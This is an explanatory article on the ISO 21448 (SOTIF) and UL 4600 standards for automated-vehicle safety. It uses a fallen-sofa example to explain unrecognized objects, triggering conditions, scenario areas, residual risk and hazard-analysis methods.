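# Unknown hazards and perception triggering conditions in ISO 21448 and UL 4600

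## Why does a fault-free automated car need further safety standards?

An automated vehicle can misread the road and hurt someone even when its sensors, computers and brakes all work as built. Older car-safety standards largely left this danger aside. The two main standards for arguing that an automated vehicle is safe when nothing in it is broken are ISO 21448, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and UL 4600, published by the American standards body UL.

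An automated car could fail to brake for a sofa that has fallen from a truck onto a motorway lane, even if its sensors deliver good data, its computers run without error and its brakes work, because its perception software has no class for sofas. At 100 km/h, the car covers about 28 metres each second and needs about 64 metres to stop with firm braking (6 m/s²). If it could first have registered the sofa from 100 metres away, a two-second delay in braking would be enough to cause a collision.

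### From sensor data to a list of objects

Most automated cars combine three kinds of sensor. A camera records a grid of colour and brightness values many times a second but does not measure distance directly. Lidar times the echoes of laser pulses to build a three-dimensional cloud of points, in which the sofa might appear as a small clump above the road surface. Radar uses radio echoes to measure an object's distance and how fast it approaches or recedes, but it captures shape only coarsely. The sofa's foam and wood reflect radar weakly, and many radar systems discount stationary echoes because bridges, signs and drain covers produce them all the time.

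Software then turns these streams into a list of objects. It picks out regions that may contain an object, assigns each region a class, matches detections across sensors and tracks each object over time. Each entry typically holds a position, size, speed and class, such as "car" or "pedestrian". In a design of this kind, the planning software, which decides when to brake or steer, uses the list, not the raw data. If the sofa is missing from the list, the planner treats the lane as empty.

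The weak point is the step that assigns the class. A neural network usually does this, after training on a large number of examples that people have labelled. Suppose it knows four classes: car, truck, pedestrian and background, the last of which covers road surface, sky and verge. For each region the network computes a score *z* for every class, and a common final step, the softmax function, turns the scores into shares:

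*p*(class *k*) = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The shares always add up to 100%. If the sofa scores 3 for background, 2 for truck, 1 for car and 0 for pedestrian, the shares are about 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. The software therefore classifies the region as background and discards it. From a slightly different view, "truck" might score highest, and the car would then track the sofa as a truck and might expect it to drive off.

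Neither answer is reliable, and the percentages do not help much. They compare the known classes with one another, and none represents an object of a kind absent from training. Training tunes the scores for examples that resemble the training data, but it does not comparably constrain the scores for a sofa, which may be low for every class or high for a wrong one. Embedded Computing Design's *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026), a trade blog post, likewise states that training data and cases never seen in development shape the behaviour of networks that recognize pedestrians, and that there is no source code to audit in the traditional sense.

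An *unrecognized object* is one that perception misses or misclassifies because it is rare or absent in the training data or missing from the class list. Developers can add a test for unfamiliar inputs, or a separate function that brakes for any solid clump of lidar points whatever its class. Both have limits, and a function that brakes for everything will also brake hard for a drifting plastic bag, even when there is traffic behind the car.

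Automated cars can handle even ordinary road situations badly. Stillman reported in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that Waymo, the leading operator of paid robotaxi rides in the United States, recalled thousands of vehicles after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. Her article does not give the technical cause, so the case is not proof of a perception failure.

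### What ISO 26262 leaves open

The car industry already had a safety standard for electronics, ISO 26262, when these problems arose. First published in 2011, it deals with *functional safety*, the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It covers random hardware faults, such as a memory cell that flips, and systematic faults, such as a programming error that makes the software depart from its design. Engineers identify hazards at the vehicle level, set safety goals, and add measures to avoid or control faults that could violate those goals.

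None of these measures helps with the sofa, because the camera passes its self-test, a second computer running the same network agrees with the first, and the software does what its developers designed it to do. ISO explicitly excluded the nominal performance of electronic systems, meaning how well they do their job when nothing has failed, from the 2011 edition of ISO 26262. The second edition, *Road vehicles. Functional safety* (ISO, 2018), remains current and is under review. In the introduction to ISO 21448, ISO (2022) explains that the ISO 26262 series addresses faults that make a system deviate from its intended functionality, which is assumed to be safe.

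A class list without sofas could itself be considered a design fault, which would put it under ISO 26262. ISO concedes that this reading is possible, but argues that the measures against such gaps differ from those against faults and so need a separate document. This seems right for the sofa, because checking the code against a specification that omits sofas does not help, and a duplicate of the same classifier is likely to repeat the mistake.

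ISO 21448 covers this case under *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), which is the absence of unreasonable risk from what a system does when it works as built but its specification or performance falls short. The standard calls this shortfall a *functional insufficiency*. The specification may have a gap, and ISO's example is an uncommon road sign that the system cannot process because nobody included it in the specification. The technology may also reach a limit, as when a sensor's range is too short. The sofa exposes a gap in the specification if the developer listed classes of objects and left sofas out, or a performance limit if the developer specified "all obstacles" and the software still misses it.

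Small changes to the example move it from one standard to another, going by the division in the 2022 edition:

| What goes wrong on the way to the sofa | Standard that deals with it |
|---|---|
| A camera cable breaks and the picture freezes | ISO 26262 |
| Everything works, but perception does not recognize the sofa | ISO 21448 |
| The car needs a watchful driver, and the driver has fallen asleep | ISO 21448, and ISO 26262 in part |
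| An attacker exploits a security hole and disables braking | ISO/SAE 21434 |
| The lidar beam injures the eye of someone removing the sofa | Standards for the technology itself, such as IEC 60825 |

### Editions and scope of ISO 21448

ISO first issued its guidance in January 2019 as a publicly available specification, which it can publish faster than a full standard. That document, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2019), is now withdrawn. ISO intended it especially for emergency braking and similar systems, and for driver assistance at automation levels 1 and 2.

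These levels come from SAE International, an engineering society, and run from 0 (no automation) to 5. At levels 1 and 2 the driver still watches the road and is expected to notice an obstacle such as the sofa. At level 3 the system monitors the road while a user stays ready to take over. At level 4 the system also handles emergencies itself, within limited conditions, and at level 5 it does so without those limits. The higher the level, the less a developer can rely on someone in the car to compensate for a perception failure.

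The full standard followed in June 2022 and covers levels 1 to 5. It also reworked the definitions to clarify how hazards arise, and added a clause on the operation phase, which begins when customers start using the function. This clause matters for the sofa because developers will discover some objects only once the cars are on the road. The standard does not cover cybersecurity threats or deliberate abuse of a feature, and ISO did not intend it for established functions such as airbags and stability control, which already have trusted test methods. It sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. The fallen sofa is an unknown hazardous scenario until somebody thinks of it.

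The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 is still current in October 2026, but ISO has begun to replace it. ISO's catalogue entry for *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) lists it as "to be revised". The revision began on 14 October 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, a project notice from DIN, the German standards institute. The draft second edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, entered the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026. Its scope statement repeats the 2022 one word for word, but the clauses may still change.

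### UL 4600 and the safety case

Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* traces UL 4600 to conversations that followed a talk at a UL event in April 2018. Mike Wagner of the safety-engineering firm Edge Case Research gave the talk a month after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Philip Koopman, then chief technology officer of the firm and a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became the standard's lead technical contributor. He said of its aim, "We're not standardizing the product. We're standardizing the safety case."

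A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its main claim might be that a driverless truck is acceptably safe on a certain motorway. Narrower claims support the main one, such as that the truck stops for or steers around debris in its lane. Analyses, simulations, track tests and road records provide the evidence for each narrower claim. This structure makes gaps easier to find. For example, an assessor could check what the debris tests contained and learn that they used tyres and cardboard boxes but nothing like a sofa.

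UL (2020) announced the first edition of UL 4600 on 1 April 2020. The second came out on 15 March 2022 with revised requirements in areas including the safety case, as UL reported. The third followed in March 2023 and added trucks to the scope, with examples specific to them, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). UL had expected in 2020 to update the standard about once a year, but the catalogue entry for its *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) still listed the third edition as the most recent in June 2026, and there is no public sign of a fourth.

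Unlike ISO 21448, UL 4600 leaves out questions about a driver's attention, because it assumes that no human supervises the driving. It is broader than ISO 21448 in covering everything on which safety may depend, including maintenance, infrastructure and support services, and faults as well as functional insufficiencies. The standard relies largely on long lists of topics, called prompt elements, that a safety case has to address or consider. UL describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, and expects design teams to extend the lists.

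ISO 21448 mainly guides development. Its clauses cover specification, the search for hazards, design changes, testing, release and operation, in that order. UL 4600 is for assessing the resulting safety argument. These roles overlap somewhat, since ISO also calls its document a "general argument framework", but the difference explains why a developer might use both. The results of the ISO activities can serve as evidence in a safety case that an assessor then checks against UL 4600. UL 4600 permits this use of other standards but does not require it.

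### Two more terms: ODD and residual risk

Both standards tie their claims to an *operational design domain* (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the developer designed the system for. One ODD might be motorways in dry weather at up to 100 km/h. An ODD helps with known weaknesses, since a developer whose lidar performs poorly in fog can exclude fog. It helps much less with unexpected hazards, such as a sofa on the road. A developer could limit the ODD to "roads free of unusual objects", but the car would then have to recognize unusual objects to know that it had left its ODD.

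*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after safety measures are applied, where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. If the developer adds sofas to the training data and programs the car to brake for unclassified obstacles, the risk from fallen sofas drops, but the car may still meet one just beyond a crest, or one too dark and low for the lidar to detect in time. Mattresses, ladders and things nobody has thought of also still pose a risk. ISO 21448 calls a risk unreasonable when society's moral concepts make it unacceptable in the given context, but gives no numerical limit. UL 4600 doesn't set an acceptable level of risk either, so the developer has to justify one that meets any legal threshold.

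### Who has to follow them?

Companies have to follow these safety standards only if a law or contract requires it. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicles*, the United States has no mandatory federal regulations specifically for automated vehicles, and companies follow UL 4600 by choice. Even when a company follows it, the public may learn little. The independent assessor can be an employee of the developer, and *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that the assessment report gives the degree of conformance but not the contents of the safety case.

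Some companies publicize outside reviews. Edge Case (formerly Edge Case Research) spent three months reviewing the truck developer Aurora's safety case against UL 4600 and ISO 26262, among other criteria, and found it "well-structured". Truck News' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora's autonomous trucking safety case* adds that the reviewers examined a sample of the evidence, and that Aurora's chief executive sits on Edge Case's board, though Aurora said he had no part in the review. Such a review is better than none, but it is hardly independent.

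Safety requirements of this kind are starting to enter law, most directly in China. A September 2025 draft rule for level 2 driver assistance would make the national SOTIF standard, GB/T 43267, a condition of market access, according to a market-research summary, the *China Vehicle Functional Safety and Safety Of The Intended Functionality Research Report* (2026). For levels 3 and 4, Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* describes a separate standard that takes effect on 1 July 2027 and includes a review of the safety case. United Nations rules for fully autonomous vehicles, adopted on 24 June 2026, apply from January 2027 and require audited safety governance and continuous monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Manufacturers that must present a safety case are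 not yet required to follow UL 4600, but they will need some method for dealing with unknown hazards.

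## What does ISO 21448 mean by a triggering condition and an unknown hazardous scenario?

In ISO 21448, a *triggering condition* is a specific condition of a driving scenario that activates a weakness in the car and so contributes to dangerous behaviour. A sofa in the lane can be a triggering condition for a car whose perception software has no class for furniture. An *unknown hazardous scenario* is one that would lead to such behaviour but that the developer has not identified. Both ideas rest on a chain of causes from the road scene to the injury. ISO sells the standard, but its free preview of the 2022 edition contains all 34 definitions. Readers without the full text depend on the table of contents and on papers by people who have read the standard to learn about the later clauses.

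### From the sofa to the injury

The chain starts with a *scenario*, a sequence of scenes over time. Each scene is a snapshot of the road, the objects on it, the weather and the state of the vehicle itself. Suppose an automated car is following a van at 100 km/h. The van changes lane, and a sofa is lying 100 metres ahead of the car.

ISO 21448 defines a triggering condition as a condition of the scenario that "serves as an initiator for a subsequent system reaction", where the reaction contributes to hazardous behaviour. Several conditions can build up gradually and act together. In the standard's example, the triggering condition is a road sign that an emergency braking system mistakes for a car ahead, causing the vehicle to brake hard unnecessarily.

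A sign or a sofa has this effect only if the system has a relevant functional insufficiency, such as the missing class. The software then produces a wrong result, which ISO calls an *output insufficiency*. For the sofa, this is an object list that shows an empty lane. If the planner relies on the camera classifier alone, the missing class is a *single-point* insufficiency. If a separate lidar check could also stop the car, the missing class is a *multiple-point* insufficiency, because the car fails to brake only when the lidar check fails too, perhaps because the sofa is black and low. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a paper on error models for AI-based driving, describes a triggering condition as a combination of scenario conditions. With the lidar check in place, the presence of a sofa is no longer enough to trigger the failure, but a sofa that is both black and low might be.

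The hazardous behaviour is that the car holds its speed. Doing nothing counts as behaviour here, and Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* that omissions are an important share of hazardous behaviours. The behaviour creates a *hazard* (a potential source of harm), in this case a car closing on an obstacle with too little room to stop. Harm follows if the hazard can injure people in the scenario and nobody gains control in time. Damage to the car or the sofa does not count as harm under this standard.

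ISO treats the chance of meeting a triggering condition separately from the chance of being in a scenario where the hazard can hurt someone. The two clearly differ for the misread road sign, because braking unnecessarily is dangerous mainly when another vehicle is close behind. They are nearly the same for the sofa, because the car hits the same object it failed to recognize. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024), the standard requires developers to account for such dependence if they use exposure to argue that the risk is lower. A developer who multiplied the rate of unrecognized objects in the lane by the rate of objects in the lane would count the sofa's rarity twice.

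Developers can act on any link of the chain:

| Link | In the sofa example | A remedy that acts here |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition | A sofa lies in the lane | The operator uses only roads that a patrol has just cleared |
| Functional insufficiency | The classifier has no class for sofas | The developer adds sofas to the class list and the training data |
| Output insufficiency | The object list shows an empty lane | A separate lidar function reports any solid obstacle |
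| Hazardous behaviour and hazard | The car holds 100 km/h and soon has too little room to stop | The developer caps the speed at 80 km/h |
| Lack of control | Nobody in the car intervenes | At level 2, an attentive driver brakes |
| Harm | The collision injures the passengers | Seat belts and airbags reduce the injuries |

With a two-second delay and firm braking (6 m/s²), the car would hit the sofa at about 56 km/h if it started at 100 km/h. From 80 km/h, it would stop after about 86 metres, well short of the sofa. The cap helps much less if the car never registers the sofa, because the car then hits it at 80 km/h.

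Adding sofas to the class list protects against sofas and perhaps similar furniture. The lidar function, the speed cap and the driver can also help against a mattress or a ladder, even if nobody at the company has thought of one. Remedies that do not depend on naming the object are therefore more valuable for unknown scenarios, though they cause some false braking, slow the journey or require a driver.

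### Gaps in the specification and limits of performance

ISO 21448 distinguishes two kinds of functional insufficiency. An *insufficiency of specification* is a gap in the specification, such as a list of object classes that omits sofas, and a *performance insufficiency* is a technical limit.

This difference affects testing. If the specification lists vehicles, people, animals and barriers, a car that drives into a sofa still meets it, and an engineer who derives tests from that list has no reason to include a sofa. If the specification covers "any object higher than 15 cm", a car that hits a sofa during a test fails it, but someone still has to run that test.

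In an intermediate case, the vehicle specification might cover "any object", while the perception team translates this into a class list without furniture. This is still a gap in the specification, because ISO 21448 includes the requirements that engineers derive for individual parts of the system. Machine learning makes the boundary hard to draw. If the class list contains "other obstacle" and only a set of training images defines it, one could call the lack of sofa pictures either a gap in the specification or a cause of poor performance, so developers would do well to check for both.

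Putze and colleagues of the German Aerospace Center give an example similar to the sofa. A truck ahead is carrying plates of ice on its roof. The automated car can observe the load only poorly, which is a performance insufficiency, so it does not increase its distance. The car also has an insufficiency of specification, a badly designed evasive manoeuvre for falling loads, which makes it swerve towards a vehicle in the next lane when the ice comes off. Either insufficiency can lead to the ice hitting the car. By the same reasoning, the danger from the sofa can begin while it is still on the truck and badly tied down.

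A specification can also be wrong without leaving anything out. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) mentions a driving automation system that its manufacturer had to recall because it was programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h), in breach of traffic law. The developer presumably knew what the car would do but misjudged whether it was acceptable.

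### The four areas

Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, give the numbers of the four areas into which ISO 21448 sorts scenarios. The table adds an example of each:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: tests confirm that the car stops for a stalled van | Area 2: tests have shown that the car misses a black tyre at night |
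| **Unknown** | Area 4: nobody has thought of a garden chair in the lane, but the car would stop for it | Area 3: nobody has thought of the sofa, and the car would hit it |

The standard is meant to reduce the risk from areas 2 and 3. According to Reichenbächer and colleagues, developers do this in area 2 by evaluating the risk and modifying the function, and in area 3 by using a suitable verification and validation strategy.

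When an engineer thinks of the sofa, or a test car comes across one, the scenario moves from area 3 to area 2. Cars on the road would still hit the sofa, so the scenario reaches area 1 only after the developer has changed the design and confirmed that the change works. A design change can also move a scenario into area 3. For example, a new lidar function might deal with the sofa but, unforeseen by anyone, make the car brake hard for a cloud of steam in dense traffic.

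A scenario's area depends on the car and its version. The same sofa can be in area 1 for a competitor's car with better obstacle detection, and a software update can move many scenarios to different areas at once.

The line between hazardous and not hazardous is also less clear than it looks in the diagram. Putze and colleagues found that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines "hazardous behaviour", even though the definitions of hazard, triggering condition and functional insufficiency all depend on it. The diagrams in ISO 21448 explain hazardous behaviour using those same terms, which makes the definitions circular. Putze and colleagues suggest starting from harm instead, defining a hazard as a potential source of harm and hazardous behaviour as behaviour that can lead to a hazard.

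This fixes the logic, but someone still has to choose a threshold. ISO 21448 lets developers set the physical limits that define when a behaviour counts as hazardous, so whether a car that brakes late and stops 30 cm from the sofa has behaved hazardously depends on the limit they choose. A lenient limit would move scenarios from area 2 to area 1 without any change to the car, so an assessor should check the limits as well as the test results.

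### The clauses as a loop

Clauses 5 to 13 of ISO 21448 guide the development work and include a route back to the start. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the full text.

The developer specifies and designs the system under clause 5 and looks for hazards under clause 6. In clause 6, engineers ask what the vehicle could do wrong and do not yet need to know why. They can list "the car does not brake for an obstacle in its lane" even if nobody has considered that the obstacle might be a sofa. They may set a hazardous behaviour aside only if each of its hazards is generally controllable or generally causes no injury. Failing to brake at motorway speed does not qualify, so the developer has to define an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk. For unrecognized objects, then, the developer usually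 knows the hazard from the beginning but lacks the list of things that could trigger it.

Clause 7 covers the search for functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, for example through expert analysis. This moves scenarios from area 3 to area 2 before any test drive. The clause ends with a decision on whether the design can be safe enough without changes. If it cannot, the developer modifies the design under clause 8 and returns to clause 5. Clause 8 has separate headings for changes to the system, restrictions on its use and handing over authority. These measures are meant to move scenarios from area 2 to area 1, and repeating the analysis may reveal any new problems they cause.

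Once the design looks adequate, the developer plans the tests under clause 9. Clause 10 covers known scenarios. Engineers test sensing, planning and actuation separately and then test the whole system, so a sofa identified under clause 7 would be a test object here. Clause 11 covers unknown scenarios, with methods such as long drives on public roads and systematic or random variation of test scenarios. These methods can reveal individual scenarios in area 3, and they also provide statistical evidence about the risk from those that remain unknown.

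In ISO's 2021 draft, the headings of clauses 10 and 11 referred to areas 2 and 3 respectively, and called the scenarios in both areas hazardous. The published headings refer only to "known scenarios" and "unknown scenarios". The later wording fits the work better because testers cannot tell beforehand whether an unknown scenario will be hazardous, and many that they find will probably turn out to be harmless (area 4). Tests of known scenarios also confirm which ones are harmless and belong in area 1.

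Under clause 12 the developer reviews the results, argues that the system is safe enough and recommends whether to release it. Clause 13 extends the loop to operation. The developer has to define a monitoring process before release, and may need to reconsider the risk when reports from the road reveal a new triggering condition.

The loop leaves developers a lot of freedom. Putze and colleagues note that binding "shall" statements appear only in the objectives at the start of each clause, which are quite abstract. A company that held a single workshop and one that spent a year studying debris on motorways could both claim to have followed clause 7.

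### What can be unknown about a scenario?

ISO 21448 defines 34 terms, but "unknown" is not one of them. ISO notes that an insufficiency can be known or unknown at a given point in the system's life, which suggests that the word describes what the developer knows at that time. On that reading, Area 3 combines several kinds of ignorance that require different work.

The developer may never have thought of the object. Testing the listed classes won't help, however carefully it is done. General obstacle detection might help, and so might driving enough to come across the object.

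Familiar conditions can also combine in a way that nobody has considered. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) describes a car whose radar has too narrow a field of view for curved roads, so it is late to detect a slower car ahead on a curve. Any developer would list curves and slower cars, but the danger arises when the two occur together.

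Koopman and Widen report a much worse case. Another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a robotaxi, which braked hard but still struck them. The robotaxi stopped, lost track of the pedestrian and then pulled over, dragging the person underneath it. Koopman and Widen reject the company's attempt to present this as an unforeseeable freak event, because the robotaxi should not have moved before establishing where the injured pedestrian was. Developers can write a rule that a car must not drive off after hitting someone until it knows where that person is, without predicting the exact sequence of collisions.

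Developers may also know about a condition but not its effect on the system. In one reported case, a robotaxi followed a long articulated bus, tracked the front half, ignored the back half and crashed into it. Its developer almost certainly knew that such buses exist. ISO calls something like this a *potential* triggering condition until its effect has been established. Testing the robotaxi behind an articulated bus might have prevented the crash, whereas thinking up more objects would not have.

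Finally, a condition can be unknown to the developer but familiar to others. Motorway crews remove fallen furniture as part of their job. Firefighters know about downed power lines and barrier tape, and robotaxis have dragged both down a street. These are probably the easiest unknown conditions to discover, since the developer can ask people or buy accident data. According to Reichenbächer and colleagues, however, the standard recommends but does not require using field experience to search for triggering conditions.

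The fallen sofa belongs mainly in this last group. The software may never have encountered one, and the person who wrote the class list may not have thought of it, but road authorities already know about this hazard. A developer would therefore have a weak excuse for calling it unforeseeable after a crash.

### Why area 3 has no observable size

Nobody can measure how much area 3 shrinks as work proceeds, although drawings of the four areas may lead readers to picture it shrinking. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review, finds that the standard gives no method or metric for determining how many hazardous scenarios there are or how likely they are to occur, although it suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk.

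A developer cannot count the scenarios in area 3 directly, because a scenario leaves the area as soon as someone identifies it as hazardous. A team that finds 50 new hazardous scenarios adds them to area 2, but still does not know whether 10 or 10,000 are left in area 3. Finding many scenarios might mean that the team has found most of them, or that there were a great many to find.

The count also depends on how finely the developer describes the road. A list of 20 types of debris grows from 20 scenarios to 3,200 if the developer also distinguishes 8 orientations, 5 light levels and 4 road surfaces, even though the road is the same. The developer could call the sofa known if the scenario is "object in the lane", but "brown sofa on its back on wet asphalt at dusk" is almost certainly unknown. A claim to have covered 95% of scenarios therefore means little without an agreed level of detail.

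Even a correct count would be a poor guide to safety. Reichenbächer and colleagues report that, in the standard, the size of each area represents the number of scenarios, not their risk. Suppose area 3 contains 1,000 scenarios that each occur once in 10 billion kilometres, and another that occurs once in a million kilometres. Finding and fixing the 1,000 rare ones would remove 99.9% of the scenarios but only about 9% of the dangerous encounters. The diagram helps developers divide up the work and reminds them that their list is incomplete, but it cannot show how much danger is left.

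Koopman and Widen criticize the standard's related assumption that the specification can become complete enough before the cars are deployed. The standard allows for gaps in the specification, which developers are expected to find through repeated testing. But the four areas give developers no way to determine when the specification is complete enough.

The same problem arises when engineers turn the causal chain into a calculation. Putze and colleagues propose an upper limit on the probability of a given harm:

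*P*(harm) ≤ Σ *P*(*T*) · *P*(*B* | *T*) · *P*(*E* | *B*, *T*) · *P*(harm | *E*, *B*, *T*)

Here *T* is a triggering condition, *B* a hazardous behaviour and *E* a hazardous event, which is the hazard combined with conditions in which it can hurt someone. The sum covers every known combination of the three. As an invented example, suppose a car meets a sofa in its lane once in 10 million kilometres and fails to brake for it in 20% of cases. The failure always produces a hazardous event, because the sofa is already in the way, and 10% of these events injure someone. The sofa then adds two injuries per billion kilometres to the total.

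Putze and colleagues state that the limit holds only if harm arises solely from combinations that the developer has identified. The sum leaves out a mattress that nobody has listed, however often the cars meet one, so the true risk can be higher than the calculated limit.

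## How are triggering conditions for perception found before release?

Engineers can search for triggering conditions under clause 7 of ISO 21448 in two ways. They can start from a known limit of a sensor or algorithm and ask which road conditions would expose it, or start from the conditions in the ODD and ask which limits each might expose. Betschinske and colleagues describe the clause in the first way, with developers searching the specification and implementation for insufficiencies, identifying triggering conditions for them, and linking the results back to the hazards.

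Engineers can identify a triggering condition, such as a black sofa lying on its back on a motorway, by starting from either a known sensor limit or the operational design domain (ODD). An engineer who knows that lidar gets few echoes from dark, low surfaces can list dark, low objects found on motorways, including shredded tyres, wet cardboard and the sofa. An engineer who starts from the ODD might note that trucks sometimes drop their loads and that nobody knows how the car would react to furniture. Starting from the sensor limit can lead to a fix that also covers objects the engineer didn't think of, since a denser lidar helps with everything dark and low. Starting from the ODD can reveal weaknesses that nobody has noted yet.

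*Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works through an example that starts from the ODD. The vehicle is a robot that has a lidar at each corner and brakes when an object comes too close. The ODD is a dry one-way road in clear weather with a stationary object at the end. At 50 km/h, the paper's formula for the minimum distance gives about 40 metres.

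The team built a database of conditions from an annex of ISO 21448 and a British standard. It branches from broad categories to fine ones, for example from environment to weather to snow to heavy snow. They added one condition at a time to the ODD and discussed with developers where it would act: on sensing, on the perception algorithms, on the decision or on the brakes. Three of the resulting rows read roughly as follows:

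| Condition added | What it might do | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy snow (visibility under 500 m, over 5 mm of precipitation an hour) | Cut the range of the lidar | The robot brakes too late and hits the object |
| Heavy fog (visibility under 200 m) | Look like a solid object | The robot brakes for nothing |
| Heavy rain (over 7.6 mm an hour) | Lengthen the braking distance on wet asphalt | The robot brakes on time but still hits the object |

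These are expert judgements, not measurements. The rows vary the weather and the road but not the object. This omission matters less for this robot than for most cars, because the robot maps which patches of ground are occupied and never assigns a class. However, its software filters out the ground before it detects objects, so an engineer could usefully ask which objects are flat enough to be filtered out too.

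### The sofa, stage by stage

Engineers can search more systematically by combining each stage of perception with a fixed set of prompts. Chemical engineers have long done this for pipes, asking what happens if there is no flow, too little flow or reverse flow. For the sofa, the table might look like this:

| Stage | Missing | Late | Wrong class | Wrong position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Black fabric returns too few lidar points | Spray from the van ahead blurs the first camera images | Does not apply | A wet road mirrors the sofa and adds false points |
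| Detection | The ground filter removes a sofa that lies flat | The software waits for more points before it reports an object | Does not apply | The software merges the sofa with a cushion in the next lane |
| Classification | "Background" scores highest | The class changes from frame to frame | "Truck" scores highest | The software fits a truck-sized box around the sofa |
| Tracking | The tracker discards an object that appears in only some frames | The tracker waits for several matching frames | The tracker keeps an early "truck" label | The tracker expects the "truck" to move on |

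Each entry suggests a test or a design change, but going through the entries one by one can miss delays that are dangerous only in combination. Suppose each of the four stages in the "late" column adds half a second. If the sofa first came into view 100 metres ahead, no single delay would cause a collision, but together they make two seconds, which is enough for the car to hit it. Duration also matters in the "missing" column. A detector that misses the sofa for a single frame does little harm, but missing it in every frame for two seconds may leave the car too little room to stop.

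Most of the table would still make sense if it described "a solid object" instead of a sofa, so a team can discover much of what could go wrong with a sofa without thinking of one. Classification is the exception, because someone has to ask which objects resemble none of the listed classes or resemble the wrong one.

### Worksheets and trees

ISO 21448 refers to versions of three established methods for this analysis: failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), fault tree analysis and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). Adee (2023) examines how well they suit automated driving in the doctoral thesis *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, written with support from the car supplier Bosch.

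FMEA starts from a list of the system's parts. For each part, engineers record in a worksheet how it could go wrong, why, what the vehicle would then do and what would prevent it. In one row, they might write that the classifier labels a solid object as background because no class fits, so the car does not brake, and that a lidar check that does not use classes would help. As Adee points out, FMEA considers only one failure at a time. The worksheet would have separate rows for the classifier that does not know sofas and the lidar check that misses black ones, and might show neither as dangerous because the other part should catch the object.

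Cause tree analysis, the standard's adaptation of fault tree analysis, can represent that combination. Engineers start from a hazardous behaviour, such as "the car does not brake for an object in its lane", and work back through its causes. An OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient, and an AND gate joins causes that must occur together. The resulting diagram shows which causes, alone or together, lead to the hazardous behaviour, and engineers can also use it to calculate the probability of that behaviour.

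Adee mainly objects to the assumptions that the calculation takes from fault trees, especially that the basic causes are independent. Suppose the classifier misses one sofa in ten and the lidar check misses one in a hundred. If the misses are independent, both fail for one sofa in a thousand. But if the lidar check misses only low black sofas, and the classifier misses all of those too, both fail for one in a hundred. Engineers can correct for a shared cause only if they suspect there is one. The tree also treats each cause as either present or absent, whereas darkness and rain vary in degree. According to Adee, engineers generally build such a tree once and seldom use test data to improve it.

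### Asking why a command was wrong

STPA, which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from a control diagram that shows which part of the system commands which other part and what feedback it receives. For each command, engineers ask when it would be dangerous to omit it, give it, give it too early or late, or stop it at the wrong moment. They then look for reasons the controller might do so and list the unsafe commands with their possible causes.

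Adee reproduces an example from ISO 21448 in which a highway pilot gives no brake command although a collision is imminent. The system wrongly treats the road as clear because its information about an obstacle's position and speed is inadequate. So far, the analysis also covers the sofa, since it applies to any obstacle. The suggested causes are badly mounted or blocked sensors and feedback delayed by a busy data connection. They do not include an object that is new to the software, although the example ends each list with "etc." STPA leads engineers to ask why the feedback was inadequate, but they have to answer from their own knowledge.

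Adee also criticizes STPA for having no way to represent chance. Rain may cause the lidar to miss an object one time and not the next. A table that links rain to a missed object cannot show whether the miss happens once in ten encounters or once in ten thousand.

### Vocabularies that a computer can combine

An *ontology* is a formal vocabulary of things and the relations between them, which software can search and combine. Developers enter kinds of objects, events, road conditions and sensor weaknesses, along with rules about what can occur together, and the software generates candidate triggering conditions. With 12 kinds of cargo, 4 ways for it to end up in the lane and 6 sensor weaknesses, the software would produce 288 candidates before applying the rules, which is probably far more than people in a workshop would list.

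*Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance* (Wan, 2025) is a master's thesis from the Technical University of Munich, with a supervisor from Mercedes-Benz. Wan built a tool for analysing triggering conditions, with an ontology that links scenarios, functional insufficiencies and hazardous manoeuvres. Wan's reason for building it was that, more than three years after ISO published the standard, there was still no mature method for identifying triggering conditions systematically.

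The vocabulary limits what such a tool can find. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) shows how this can happen with a similar approach. It describes the ODD in six layers, which cover road geometry, road furniture and rules, temporary changes, moving objects, the environment and digital information. It then combines these layers with 21 behaviours the vehicle must master, such as emergency braking, to produce families of test scenarios.

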